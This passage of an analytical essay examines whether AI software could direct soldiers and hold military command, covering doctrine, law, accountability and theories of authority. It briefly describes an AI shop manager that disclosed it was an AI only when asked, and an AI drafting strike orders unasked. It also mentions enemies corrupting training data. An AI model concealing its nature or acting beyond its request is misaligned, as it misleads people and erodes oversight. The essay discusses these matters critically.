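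A difficulty for the minotaur argument is that machine speed matters most in missile defence and network defence, where there are few people to direct, and less in infantry combat, which needs the most people. The argument is strongest for work between these extremes, such as towed artillery. The target may move within minutes, so planning has to be fast, and a crew still has to load and aim the gun.

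Jamming reduces the advantage of machine speed. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. A squad that takes its instructions from a distant server would get none once the enemy jammed the link. Software in the soldiers' own equipment could keep working, but its information about anything the squad couldn't see would be out of date.

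An enemy can also exploit the way the software makes decisions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that opponents will corrupt training data and feed systems deceptive inputs. If they worked out how a program chose safe routes, for example, they could mine those routes. Enemies deceive human commanders too, but one successful trick against a shared program could mislead every unit that uses it.

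Wilcox and Metcalf argue that machine planners would also fail when something unprecedented happens, because their performance depends on the data behind them. In the third DASH sprint, the best tool handled unfamiliar problems better than people did, but those problems were new only to the participants. Someone at the Air Force had understood them well enough to write the briefing material, including the odds that particular missiles and jammers would work, and nobody would have those odds in a real surprise.

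Armies already cope with surprise and broken communications through *mission command*, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that enemy tanks can't cross the river. If she sees the tanks heading for shallow water upstream, she can move her platoon there without asking. A soldier who gets only an instruction through his headset to stand at the bridge wouldn't know to move, because he doesn't know what the instruction is for.

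Wilcox and Metcalf regard mission command as a core American advantage and fear that AI would undermine it. They argue that mission command depends on trust and on a commander's sense of the troops' morale and abilities, which software can't reproduce. But software could at least pass on a task's purpose along with the task. The DASH briefing material included the commander's intent, and an officer writing in War on the Rocks reports that he learned, after some failures, to convey his intent to AI agents.

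Accepting initiative from subordinates would be a bigger change. When the lieutenant moved her platoon, the software would have to treat her decision as a possible improvement and plan around it. Some dispatch programs instead penalise drivers for declining trips. An army that bought similar software would lose much of what mission command offers, even if every instruction came with a reason.

Armies might be slow to adopt machine direction even if faster decisions would win battles. In the War College podcast, Sparrow said that armed forces could feel forced into it by what an enemy was doing, or what they thought it was doing. Scharre replied that militaries had so far moved slowly. AI made up only about 1% of the American defence budget in 2023, and services tend to resist technologies that threaten their identity, as cavalry officers resisted the tank. He also thought militaries would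 welcome a machine that reacted quickly but hesitate over one whose moves they didn't understand.

American leaders have since become more ambitious. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, as promising an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains". But in September, *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Air Force still needed new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators would be comfortable with AI agents.

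### Whether soldiers will defer

The fourth premise has the most experimental support. People often follow software that is usually right, especially when they have no time to check it. The War College exercise strengthens this premise, because a player defended the machine's plan even though his team knew it was flawed. The exercise also weakens the first premise, because the machine planned badly.

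In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast conversation with Lushenko and Sparrow, Henschke says he thinks training can help, and he compares it to training in the law of war. He supposes that a century ago many soldiers thought such training was impractical or would hurt their chances of winning, yet armies now teach people when to question an order. They could teach soldiers when to question an AI system's commands in the same way.

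Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult an AI model, and that planners make models fail during their own training to learn what the failures look like. Their exercise suggests that thinking first is not enough. The organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first, but once the players were allowed to ask it for a plan, that plan still anchored their thinking.

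Training can also make soldiers more deferential to machines. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the War College, says his research with Sparrow found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare. He adds that senior officers have learned to support AI capabilities they do not trust, because they believe those capabilities will keep American forces ahead. An army with such leaders might train its soldiers to take direction from machines.

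Experience with a useful tool has a similar effect. An American lieutenant who was sceptical at the start of the third DASH sprint came to trust the AI tools, although she described some of their outputs as only "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been well placed. Henschke distinguishes between how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves, and a soldier who rejected most of a good system's advice would do worse than one who followed it. But the organisers observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs), so she got no practice at spotting them.

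Designers could also have the software prompt officers to enter their own plan before it displays one, or list the available fuel and ammunition beside each proposal. A stock list might have exposed the flaw in Donovan's plan at once. These measures take time, though, which soldiers will lack if the third premise is right. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* similarly argues that human oversight becomes less effective at correcting errors in a crisis. Training and design can therefore help a good deal when a staff has an hour to plan, but much less when a crew has ten seconds.

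Deference by staff officers would also look different from deference by soldiers. If a staff adopts a machine's plan and a colonel issues it under her own name, the troops receive an ordinary order from a person. The machine would then be directing the headquarters, and the troops might not know that software was involved.

### What chess suggests

The centaur idea takes its name from chess, which also provides some of the best evidence against it. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were weaker players than many of their opponents but better at deciding which program to consult and when to follow its advice. For some years, a person and a program together could beat either one alone.

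The best chess engines no longer benefit from a human partner. Centaur teams, which pair a person with an engine, had an advantage only while people could still see things the engines missed. If military planning follows the same course, the success of centaur teams today would be poor evidence that people will still lead in twenty years.

War differs from chess in ways that favour people. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play unlimited practice games. Commanders and the software advising them have none of these advantages, so human planners may remain useful for much longer than they did in chess. Chess also requires no physical effort, so people had nothing left to contribute once engines surpassed them. In war, soldiers would still have to do physical work, such as carrying ammunition, even if machines planned better than people.

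A general could still act as what Kasparov calls a shepherd, choosing one program for supply and another for air defence and replacing either if it performed badly. But a driver in the supply convoy would go where the program sent him, so the lower ranks could still be minotaurs.

A shepherd must also be able to tell a good program from a bad one. In chess this is easy, because two engines can play a thousand games overnight. An army can compare two battle-planning programs only in war or in simulations, whose accuracy is uncertain.

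### Land, sea, air and space

Land warfare offers the most scope for machine direction. Most robots fail in forests, mud and ruined buildings, so armies will probably need infantry for a long time. The same conditions make infantry combat hard to direct from a screen, because soldiers notice things that cameras miss. Machine direction is more likely to start with artillery and supply, where tasks are easier to specify and resemble civilian dispatch work.

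At sea, people still have to load weapons and maintain engines, but Sparrow and Henschke think software could plan routes, control air defences and rank targets. A ship carries both its crew and its computers, so jamming would not cut the sailors off from the machine directing them. Sparrow expects onboard computers to take over the command functions underwater, where radio barely works. Yet when he asked people who predicted that AI would outperform humans whether they would build their next submarines with no room for a crew, few said they would.

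In the air, machines already rank threats for people because so much is moving so fast. Sparrow thinks there will be only a few more generations of crewed combat aircraft. If he is right, software will have fewer pilots to direct, though ground crews will still refuel and rearm the aircraft that return. He expects warfare in space to be entirely robotic, so people would take part only from the ground.

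The four cases support different predictions. Machine decisions are likely to reduce the number of people involved where robots work well. Where they work badly, many people will remain, and how far software directs them will depend on communications and on how much discretion commanders allow.

### What armed forces use now

Armed forces use AI mainly to recommend targets and plans. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staffs identify and choose targets. Defense One reported in September 2026 that the system was becoming the Pentagon's "everything app". The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes a sprint it held in July 2026, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. In each case a person formally decides what to do with the recommendation.

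The person's share of the decision varies. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said such systems were only tools for analysts. If the report is accurate, Lavender came close to choosing the targets, though officers still ordered the attacks.

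Some AI tools have proved useful in combat without any sign that they direct people. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that the head of US Air Force special operations credited one tool with saving many aircraft in the war in Iran. A tool could do this by warning crews of danger while leaving every decision to them.

Task allocation is closer to machine direction. A 2022 newspaper report compared Ukraine's artillery software to Uber. Like a dispatch program, the software can assign targets to crews. An officer who reviews each assignment and often changes it remains in charge, but one who passes every assignment on has left the allocation to the software. The comparison to Uber does not show which happened more often.

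No armed force has announced that software may give soldiers binding orders on its own authority. War on the Rocks mentions a July 2000 proposal for a "machine commander" and a British officer's more recent suggestion that the army promote a robot to corporal and place people under it. American policy goes against this idea. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, which ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, requires autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command".

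## Whether a machine can hold military command

A system can follow the chain of command without having a place in it. To have a place, it would need to hold command, or at least authority delegated by a commander, and armed forces have precise rules about who can hold either.

### What doctrine means by command

American joint doctrine defines *command* as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". *Command and control* is the use of that authority, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Writers often merge the two. Wilcox and Metcalf use the second definition for command, while van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, use almost the same words for command and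 control.

One person holds command of a unit, but command and control involves many people and devices, including planners, radio operators and map displays. Software could therefore perform most command and control tasks without holding command.

US Army doctrine also distinguishes the "art of command", which covers judgement, experience and leadership, from the "science of control", the procedures and information systems that support it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that command is a fundamentally human art because a commander has to inspire people under extreme stress. This is a reason to expect machines to command badly, but it does not show that a machine could never hold command, since a colonel who inspires nobody still holds it until someone relieves him.

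### Designation, authority and responsibility

A commander must be properly designated. US Army regulations reserve command for service members who hold a rank and are eligible to command. No civilian except the President may exercise command, although a civilian may supervise an installation where soldiers work. Even the headquarters that the Pentagon is creating for drone warfare will have a human commander. The Pentagon plans to send the President its choice for the four-star post by January 7, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These rules exclude machines today, but lawmakers and officials could rewrite them.

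A commander also needs authority over the assigned forces. Under American military law, service members commit an offence if they disobey a lawful order from a superior officer, or from another member of the armed forces whom they have a duty to obey. Software is neither, so ignoring its instructions is not an offence in itself. But a general could order every gun crew to accept the fire missions that a program assigns. The program's instructions would then bind the crews, even though the program had no authority of its own, because a gunner who refused a mission would be disobeying the general. The international rule that pilots must follow their collision-warning system works in much the same way.

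Responsibility is the hardest requirement of command for a machine to meet. Army regulations let commanders delegate authority but not overall responsibility for what their units do. A machine could meet part of this requirement, since its logs might show how it reached a decision and the army could relieve it of its post by switching it off. But even under new regulations, a court-martial could not punish it, because a program has no liberty, pay or reputation to lose.

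### Command in name

A machine could do much of a commander's work without holding command, by filling the role that staff officers fill now. Staff officers draft plans, propose targets and issue orders in the commander's name, and those orders bind the troops because they are legally the commander's own.

Wilcox and Metcalf illustrate this with a fictional NATO headquarters. One AI system detects a drone swarm and recommends firing on it. Another, without being asked, drafts the strike orders, reassigns air defences and fills in a notice invoking the alliance's mutual-defence clause. The officer on duty has 60 seconds to press "authorize". She has the authority to refuse, but the software has done everything except make the decision, and jamming prevents her from checking its information with troops on the ground.

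Tasking (deciding which unit does what) creates a similar problem at a larger scale. If software issued 2,000 instructions a day in a brigade commander's name, and she reviewed them for twelve hours straight, she would have less than 22 seconds for each. A brigade commander doesn't review every instruction her captains give either, but each captain is accountable for his own orders and can question hers. If software replaced the captains, she would still be responsible for all 2,000 instructions, and nobody between her and the soldiers would share that responsibility.

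When a machine assigns tasks to troops, their human commander can lose real command by degrees. She still has it if she sets the purpose and limits of the operation, learns about bad instructions soon enough to stop them, and has staff who can take over assigning tasks. If none of this is true, she keeps the title of commander but doesn't control the force.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including crewed and remotely operated armed platforms. It mainly requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials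 must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The United States deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". According to Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, American officials thought "control" might be too restrictive, because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. An American delegation told a UN meeting that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if he only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. The delegation added that automation can be a way to implement human judgment.

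The directive may have changed since then. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest. The update the President ordered in June was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

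Congress may itself define what the requirement for human judgement means. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 committee proposal that would put that requirement into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

### Meaningful human control

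Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase *meaningful human control*, which has no single agreed definition. Van Diggelen and colleagues define it as people making every moral decision, with enough time, information and awareness of the situation to do so properly. They count a decision as moral if it affects human values such as physical safety, privacy or freedom. Under this definition, machines may still carry out moral decisions that people have already made.

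This line is hard to draw in practice. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the crew that fired it at a particular ship. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain type of engine noise follows a less precise instruction, and an uncrewed vessel told to "neutralise threats" has to interpret what a threat is. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that experts will have to judge whether a machine is carrying out a decision or making one.

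They also distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *real-time control*, which they exercise as it happens. Prior control gives people more time to think but less knowledge of the circumstances than real-time control does. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while leaving room for late changes. On this view, several people can share control over days or weeks, so a short final approval does not by itself prove that control was meaningless.

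### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva failed on November 21, 2026, to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

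The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

### What these rules mean for orders to soldiers

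The American directive and the UN talks concern machines that use force, so they barely cover machines that direct people. A soldier with an ordinary rifle is not operating an autonomous weapon, even if software in his headset chose the target and directed him into position. CSIS proposes a broader definition that would bring the targeting software under the directive. The directive would still not cover an instruction to drive a supply truck down a road that may be mined, because the driver uses no force.

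Van Diggelen and colleagues' account of meaningful human control goes further. In their account, sending a driver down that road is a moral decision because it affects his physical safety, so a person would have to make it. This may be too broad, since a guard rota also affects soldiers' safety and a person would have to draw that up too. They also rule out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, which, read literally, would forbid software from recommending targets.

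Older law comes closer to a rule about who may lead soldiers. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a militia qualifies for the rights of a belligerent only if, among other things, its commander is "a person responsible for his subordinates". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, requires armed forces to be under a command that is responsible to their side for its subordinates' conduct. The drafters wanted to exclude armed bands that answered to nobody, and they were not thinking of machines. A force with a responsible human general would probably satisfy both texts, even if software directed every squad.

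The June 2026 memorandum's requirement that autonomous systems respect the chain of command is similarly limited. It would count against software that countermanded an officer, but not clearly against software that gave soldiers instructions because an officer had told it to.

### Command responsibility and superior orders

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets three main conditions for military commanders. The commander must have had effective control over the forces. He must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or were about to. He must also have failed to take reasonable steps within his power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution. A captain who learns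 that his platoon is killing prisoners and does nothing meets all three conditions.

If software directs a platoon that a captain commands only in name, the captain still has effective control if he can countermand the software and have soldiers arrested. He may know less about what the platoon is doing, because the software's instructions don't go through him, but its logs could help a prosecutor show what he should have known. A machine in his place could do some of a commander's duties, perhaps better than he does. It could watch the platoon's cameras all night and report a killing to the military police within seconds, but no court could convict it if it failed to report one.

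The doctrine also has a gap, because it covers only crimes by subordinates. If software wrongly picks a target and a soldier attacks it in good faith, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, give the example of a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have classified it as military. They argue that liability should depend on how the person and the machine interacted in each case, and that a human in the loop is not in itself a safeguard.

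An American court-martial rejected the defence of superior orders in 1971, when it convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. The Rome Statute allows the defence for a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The order must also come from a government or a superior, so an instruction from software would not count unless a person with authority backed it.

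### A target approved in ten seconds

Suppose software marks a van as an ammunition carrier with 94% confidence and assigns it to a soldier with a guided missile. An officer has ten seconds to decide and approves the attack. The soldier sees a van of the right colour in the right place and fires, but the van is carrying a family.

A court would probably not convict the soldier of a war crime, because he did not mean to attack civilians and the officer's order he acted on did not look unlawful. If he had seen children through the windows, the officer's approval would not have protected him.

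The officer is responsible for her own decision. Additional Protocol I requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. What was feasible depends on why she had only ten seconds. If the van was about to resupply a rocket launcher that was firing on her troops, she may have had no time to check further. If it had been parked for an hour, the deadline came from the software's settings, and she could have asked for a drone to take a closer look, though a careless mistake is not always a war crime.

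How much judgement she exercised also depends on what happened before those ten seconds. If officers had spent a week defining which vehicles the software could mark, they had already made part of the decision. If nobody had, and she approved whatever appeared, the American delegation's remark about pressing a button by reflex would describe her well. At ten seconds each, she could approve 2,880 targets in an eight-hour shift. If the software were wrong about one in a hundred, she would approve about 29 mistaken attacks.

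The colonel who set the time limit may bear more blame than either of them. Suppose earlier reviews had shown that the software mistook family vans for ammunition carriers, and he kept the limit anyway. Command responsibility would apply to him only if the officers' approvals were crimes, so prosecutors might have to show that his own decision broke the law. If the attack violated the law of war, the state would owe reparation whoever or whatever chose the target. But quite possibly no individual committed a crime. The colonel held command throughout, the officer exercised some of his authority for ten seconds, and the software selected the van the soldier would fire at.

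An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a similar situation with a 90-second limit, in which a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise on a target recommended by an ally's AI. The writer argues that Australia has not published a standard for such decisions, so officers have to invent a procedure on the spot. One suggested remedy is a script of five questions for the legal officer, which would allow two seconds per question if there were only ten seconds. One of the questions is whether the target can be identified as lawful without relying on the AI.

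### Trained handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems somewhat as handlers treat combat dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but after months of working with it he can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood argues that this kind of familiarity with an AI system matters more than a technical explanation of its behaviour.

Handlers would take part in an AI system's training, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order an attack, but the handler would decide whether it was lawful to use the system and could halt the strike. Afterwards, the handler would help with repairs and have a say in any retraining. The handler would also be responsible for what the system did, as a dog handler is responsible for what the dog does when he takes off its muzzle.

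Wood worries that handlers could grow too attached to their systems. One American soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests pairing a handler with a program and loading it into replaceable machines, so that the handler would keep the same partner after losing a machine.

The strongest doubt is whether a handler's instincts would work when they mattered most. A handler who watched 2,000 training runs of a system that fails once in a thousand would see about two failures, too few to learn the warning signs. Wood concedes that handlers can't be sure how a system will behave in an unfamiliar environment, that enemies may corrupt its training data, and that one error could spread across many networked machines. A software update could also change a system's behaviour overnight, far faster than a dog's changes, so that months of familiarity would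 mislead the handler. The proposal is still a sketch, and Wood calls for empirical research on real teams. If the approach failed, the handler could become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

A handler would need authority over the software, but a soldier who takes instructions from a headset is subordinate to it. If software directed a squad, the handler would have to be someone else, perhaps the squad leader, who knew the software well enough to tell the squad when to ignore it.

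### Teams of operators

Another proposal is to put a team of trained operators in charge of a group of autonomous weapons. The operators would watch how the weapons behaved across the battlefield instead of approving each shot, and would intervene if, for example, several drones began circling a hospital. One operator could follow the weapons' movements while another checked their targets, so the team could notice patterns that a single person approving one target after another would miss.

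A team can catch more errors than one person, but only if its members do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose each operator has a 50% chance of noticing a wrong target. If five operators judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 3%. If they all rely on the same false track on the same display, that chance could be close to 50%, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. The risk of shared mistakes is the strongest doubt about the proposal, because the operators would normally get their picture of the battlefield from the same network that feeds the weapons.

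Giving some operators a separate source of information, such as a radio link to troops near the target, would help. But the operators would need time to compare what they knew, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because there may be no time. A team can also misunderstand its own members, as happened in the second Patriot shootdown.

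## Whether machine direction of people can be legitimate

A legislature could change military regulations to give a program the right to command a squad. The soldiers could still ask whether they ought to obey it, just as people under a dictator can ask whether they ought to obey laws he passed by the correct procedure. This is the question of moral legitimacy. The best-known theory of moral legitimacy sets conditions on what orders do for the people who follow them, but few on who or what may give the orders.

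### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority has to help people act on reasons they already have. It is legitimate over a particular person, on a particular matter, if two conditions hold. The first, known as the *normal justification thesis*, is that she would act better on the reasons that apply to her anyway if she tried to follow the authority's instructions than if she didn't. The second is that acting on the right reasons in that matter is more important than deciding for herself.

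The reasons that apply to a person go beyond her own interests. A soldier's reasons include her duty to her comrades and, in a just war, to the people she is defending. An order can therefore serve her reasons, in Raz's sense, even if she dies carrying it out.

Raz also holds that a valid order replaces the reasons behind it. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the merits and rules. The loser cannot then cite the merits against the ruling, because the arbitrator has already weighed them and they would be counted twice. But the ruling replaces only the reasons the arbitrator was supposed to weigh, so a ruling on who owns a car does not affect the reasons against driving it drunk.

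This test does not require the authority to be human. Suppose a fire service has software that predicts when a burning building will collapse and signals crews to leave, and its record is much better than a typical firefighter's. If a firefighter can't reliably spot the software's errors, she should leave when the signal sounds rather than weigh it against how the ceiling looks. But if she hears a child in the next room, the signal does not replace that reason to stay, because the software was estimating only the risk of collapse.

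A colleague might be good enough at spotting the software's errors to do better by overruling it selectively. On Raz's account, the software would then have no authority over him, at least on grounds of skill. Raz accepted this kind of result, writing in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs. But if the crew's safety depends on everyone leaving together, even the expert has a reason to go when the others go. The rule that pilots must follow their collision-warning system is similarly based on the need to coordinate.

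In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) sets Raz's account against Robert Wolff's argument that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Wolff thought people have a duty to decide for themselves what is right, and that they neglect this duty if they do something because someone told them to. His argument would apply to human officers as much as to machines. On Raz's theory, however, people can use their own judgement to decide whom to follow. A firefighter who studies the software's record before a fire and resolves to obey it has already exercised her judgement.

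Philosophers also disagree about whether an order can completely exclude other reasons. According to *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Gur accepts that there can be reasons not to act on other reasons, but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid ones altogether. On a view like his, the firefighter should give the signal great weight but could ignore it if she saw the sensor lying in a bucket of water. Raz allowed for something similar by distinguishing *clear* mistakes from *great* ones. A person can see a clear mistake without redoing the whole calculation, so watching for clear mistakes does not defeat the purpose of having an authority.

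### What Raz's conditions rule out

Legal scholars, including Cyr (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, have applied the theory to AI for some years. The theory suits a machine that is demonstrably better at a task, but it excludes much of the direction that machines now give people.

The instructions have to serve the reasons of the person who receives them. A dispatch program that skilfully maximises a platform's income may do nothing for the driver's reasons. She may still have to follow its instructions because she signed a contract, but then she owes obedience to the company, regardless of how skilful the program is.

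Some matters are also off limits to machines because people should decide them for themselves. A program might predict better than a woman can which of two men would make her happy, or which party would serve her interests, but it would still have no right to tell her whom to marry or how to vote. This objection does not apply when a program assigns warehouse workers to shelves, but it would apply if the program told them whether to join a union.

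People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate, or at least to form reliable beliefs about it, and this condition is harder to meet. Placani criticises the theory on this point in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The firefighter can look up the software's past decisions, but a soldier has no comparable record for a battle-planning program, and a software update may make last year's record irrelevant. A courier usually can't find out whether the app serves anyone's reasons but the owner's. If the condition is sound, excellent software could still lack authority because its owner kept the evidence secret.

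In an essay on law, Raz added that an authoritative instruction must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of how people ought to behave. Whether a program has views is debatable, but its instruction "Leave the building now" can still meet this condition, because it only has to be presented as a view. Drawing a name from a drum to decide who works on Friday does not meet it, because nobody would present the result as a view about who ought to work.

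### Treating people as mere means

Immanuel Kant held that people must treat one another as ends and never solely as means, which requires respect for each person's capacity to choose. Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to see how machines could show such respect. The objection is that if machines cannot, an army that puts soldiers under a machine's direction lets the machine use them as mere tools.

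Sparrow and Henschke separate this from the worry that an AI general would waste lives, for example by sacrificing infantry to clear the way for a more powerful uncrewed system. They regard that worry as doubt about the software's quality, which evidence of victories and lower casualties should eventually settle. I don't think casualty figures could settle all of it.

Software could reduce total losses and still sacrifice a soldier to save a vehicle, on terms that nobody would defend to the soldier's face. But people would have set those terms, or neglected to set any, so the disrespect would come from them.

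This points to a gap in the Kantian argument. Only something with purposes can use a person as a means, and a machine that cannot respect a person may also be unable to use one, just as a falling tree cannot. The general who deploys the software does have purposes, so the question is whether she respects her soldiers when she puts them under its direction.

Sparrow and Henschke reply that human command raises the same problem, because officers also sacrifice soldiers' lives for larger purposes. Soldiers consent to this when they enlist, but someone who enlisted to serve under officers has not obviously agreed to serve under software. An army could get this consent by telling recruits beforehand, though conscripts don't consent to serve under either. Employers can get consent more easily, but they can also fail to. Luna, an AI shop manager, sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when applicants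 asked.

### Power that owes no reasons

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this condition *domination*. Arbitrary power dominates people, but laws do not if they come from a process of deliberation that tracks the citizens' interests. Sparrow and Henschke set out the case that machines' power over people is always arbitrary, because deliberation consists of giving and answering reasons and machines cannot take part in it.

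The second premise looks weaker than it did in 2023. An AI agent can now explain a rota and change it in response to an objection. But the explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and a master who explains his decisions still dominates people if nothing compels him to give way. On the republican view, protection comes from limits on power, such as published rules and a right of appeal to someone independent. Software that assigns night shifts by a published rule, with an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, could dominate workers less than a foreman who gives those shifts to people he dislikes.

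The power may also belong to someone other than the machine. The political theorists James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that algorithms in the gig economy can help a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. If so, replacing the software with a human dispatcher would not end the domination.

Sparrow and Henschke observe that soldiers are arguably already subject to the arbitrary power of their superiors. That is a fair reply for armies, which have always restricted freedom more than other institutions, but a weaker one for a government that wants software to direct its citizens. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes cannot completely explain democratic authority. Scott Hershovitz similarly argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test is inadequate for political authorities. If a program drew up a national budget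 that served everyone better than the one parliament would have passed, citizens could admit that and still complain that they had no say in it.

### Who may make a demand

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways to give someone who is standing on your foot a reason to move. You could let him see that you are in pain, which gives him a reason to relieve it, as it would anyone able to help. Or you could demand that he get off. If he accepts the demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he stays where he is.

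For Darwall, authority always involves accountability between persons, so someone has practical authority over you only if you are answerable to him for complying with his valid demands. Those with the standing to make a demand on their own behalf can also release people from it or forgive them for ignoring it. Software can delete a worker's warning for lateness, but it is hard to see how she could owe the software an apology or how it could forgive her. If nobody can be answerable to a machine, a machine can't have authority, however good its instructions are.

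By the same reasoning, Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz's test fails because it supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". If a friend offered you £1,000 to believe that it was raining, you would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence of rain. In the same way, the benefits of obeying someone may give you a reason to treat him as an authority without giving him any right to your obedience. A neighbour's great skill with money does not give him a right to direct your savings. Hershovitz similarly argues in *The Role of Authority* that being able to do what authorities do is not enough to make someone an authority.

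In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas defend Raz against Darwall's strongest criticism, although they prefer a thinner account than either man's. They start from the idea that practical authority is simply normative authority over action, as opposed to belief. Nothing in that account obviously excludes a machine.

Even if Darwall is right, people may have excellent reasons to do what a machine tells them. He imagines someone who avoids stepping on people's feet and thinks he has the weightiest of reasons to do so, but denies that he answers to anyone for it. A firefighter could take the same attitude toward the software's evacuation signal. She would owe the software nothing, though she might owe it to her crew and her chief to leave when the signal sounded. The relational objection therefore allows machines to direct people, but only if there is a person behind the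 machine to whom those people are answerable and who will listen to their reasons for disobeying.

Owens's account of commands leads to a similar conclusion. He writes that to command someone is to communicate an intention to put them under an obligation by that very communication. A program may have no such intention, but a chief can intend every signal the program issues to bind her crews, as a road authority intends every red light to bind drivers. Himma would deny that the program itself was an authority, because it is not self-aware. But he is analysing how people use the word "authority". His argument does not settle whether they should follow the program, and he treats the moral justification of authority as a separate question.

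### What machine command says about people

Sparrow and Henschke also feel that something would be wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths, even if every other objection failed. Humans are valuable in a way that machines are not, and placing people under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines are more important, or at least better.

People can follow something without implying that it ranks above them. Surgeons work through checklists, and nobody thinks pilots demean themselves by obeying a collision warning. The attitude an arrangement expresses depends on the reasons for it and on who has to live under it. An army that adopted machine direction because it brought more soldiers home would show concern for them, whereas one that kept human officers for its own citizens and put foreign recruits under software would show that it valued the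 recruits less.

Other people's reactions matter too. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow imagined asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he was there and hearing that a computer had told him to go there. He thought this answer would hurt an army's efforts to win over the population. Henschke expected civilians to distrust a force whose strategy came from AI, even if the force obeyed all the laws of war. Both predictions concern whether people would accept such a force, which is different from whether it would be morally legitimate.

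Attitudes may soften as people grow up with the technology. Sparrow warned that this could happen because people learn from experience that the old fears were silly, or because they lose something valuable and no longer notice. A poll in 2050 that found soldiers content under machine direction would not show which had happened.

### Someone to answer for a death

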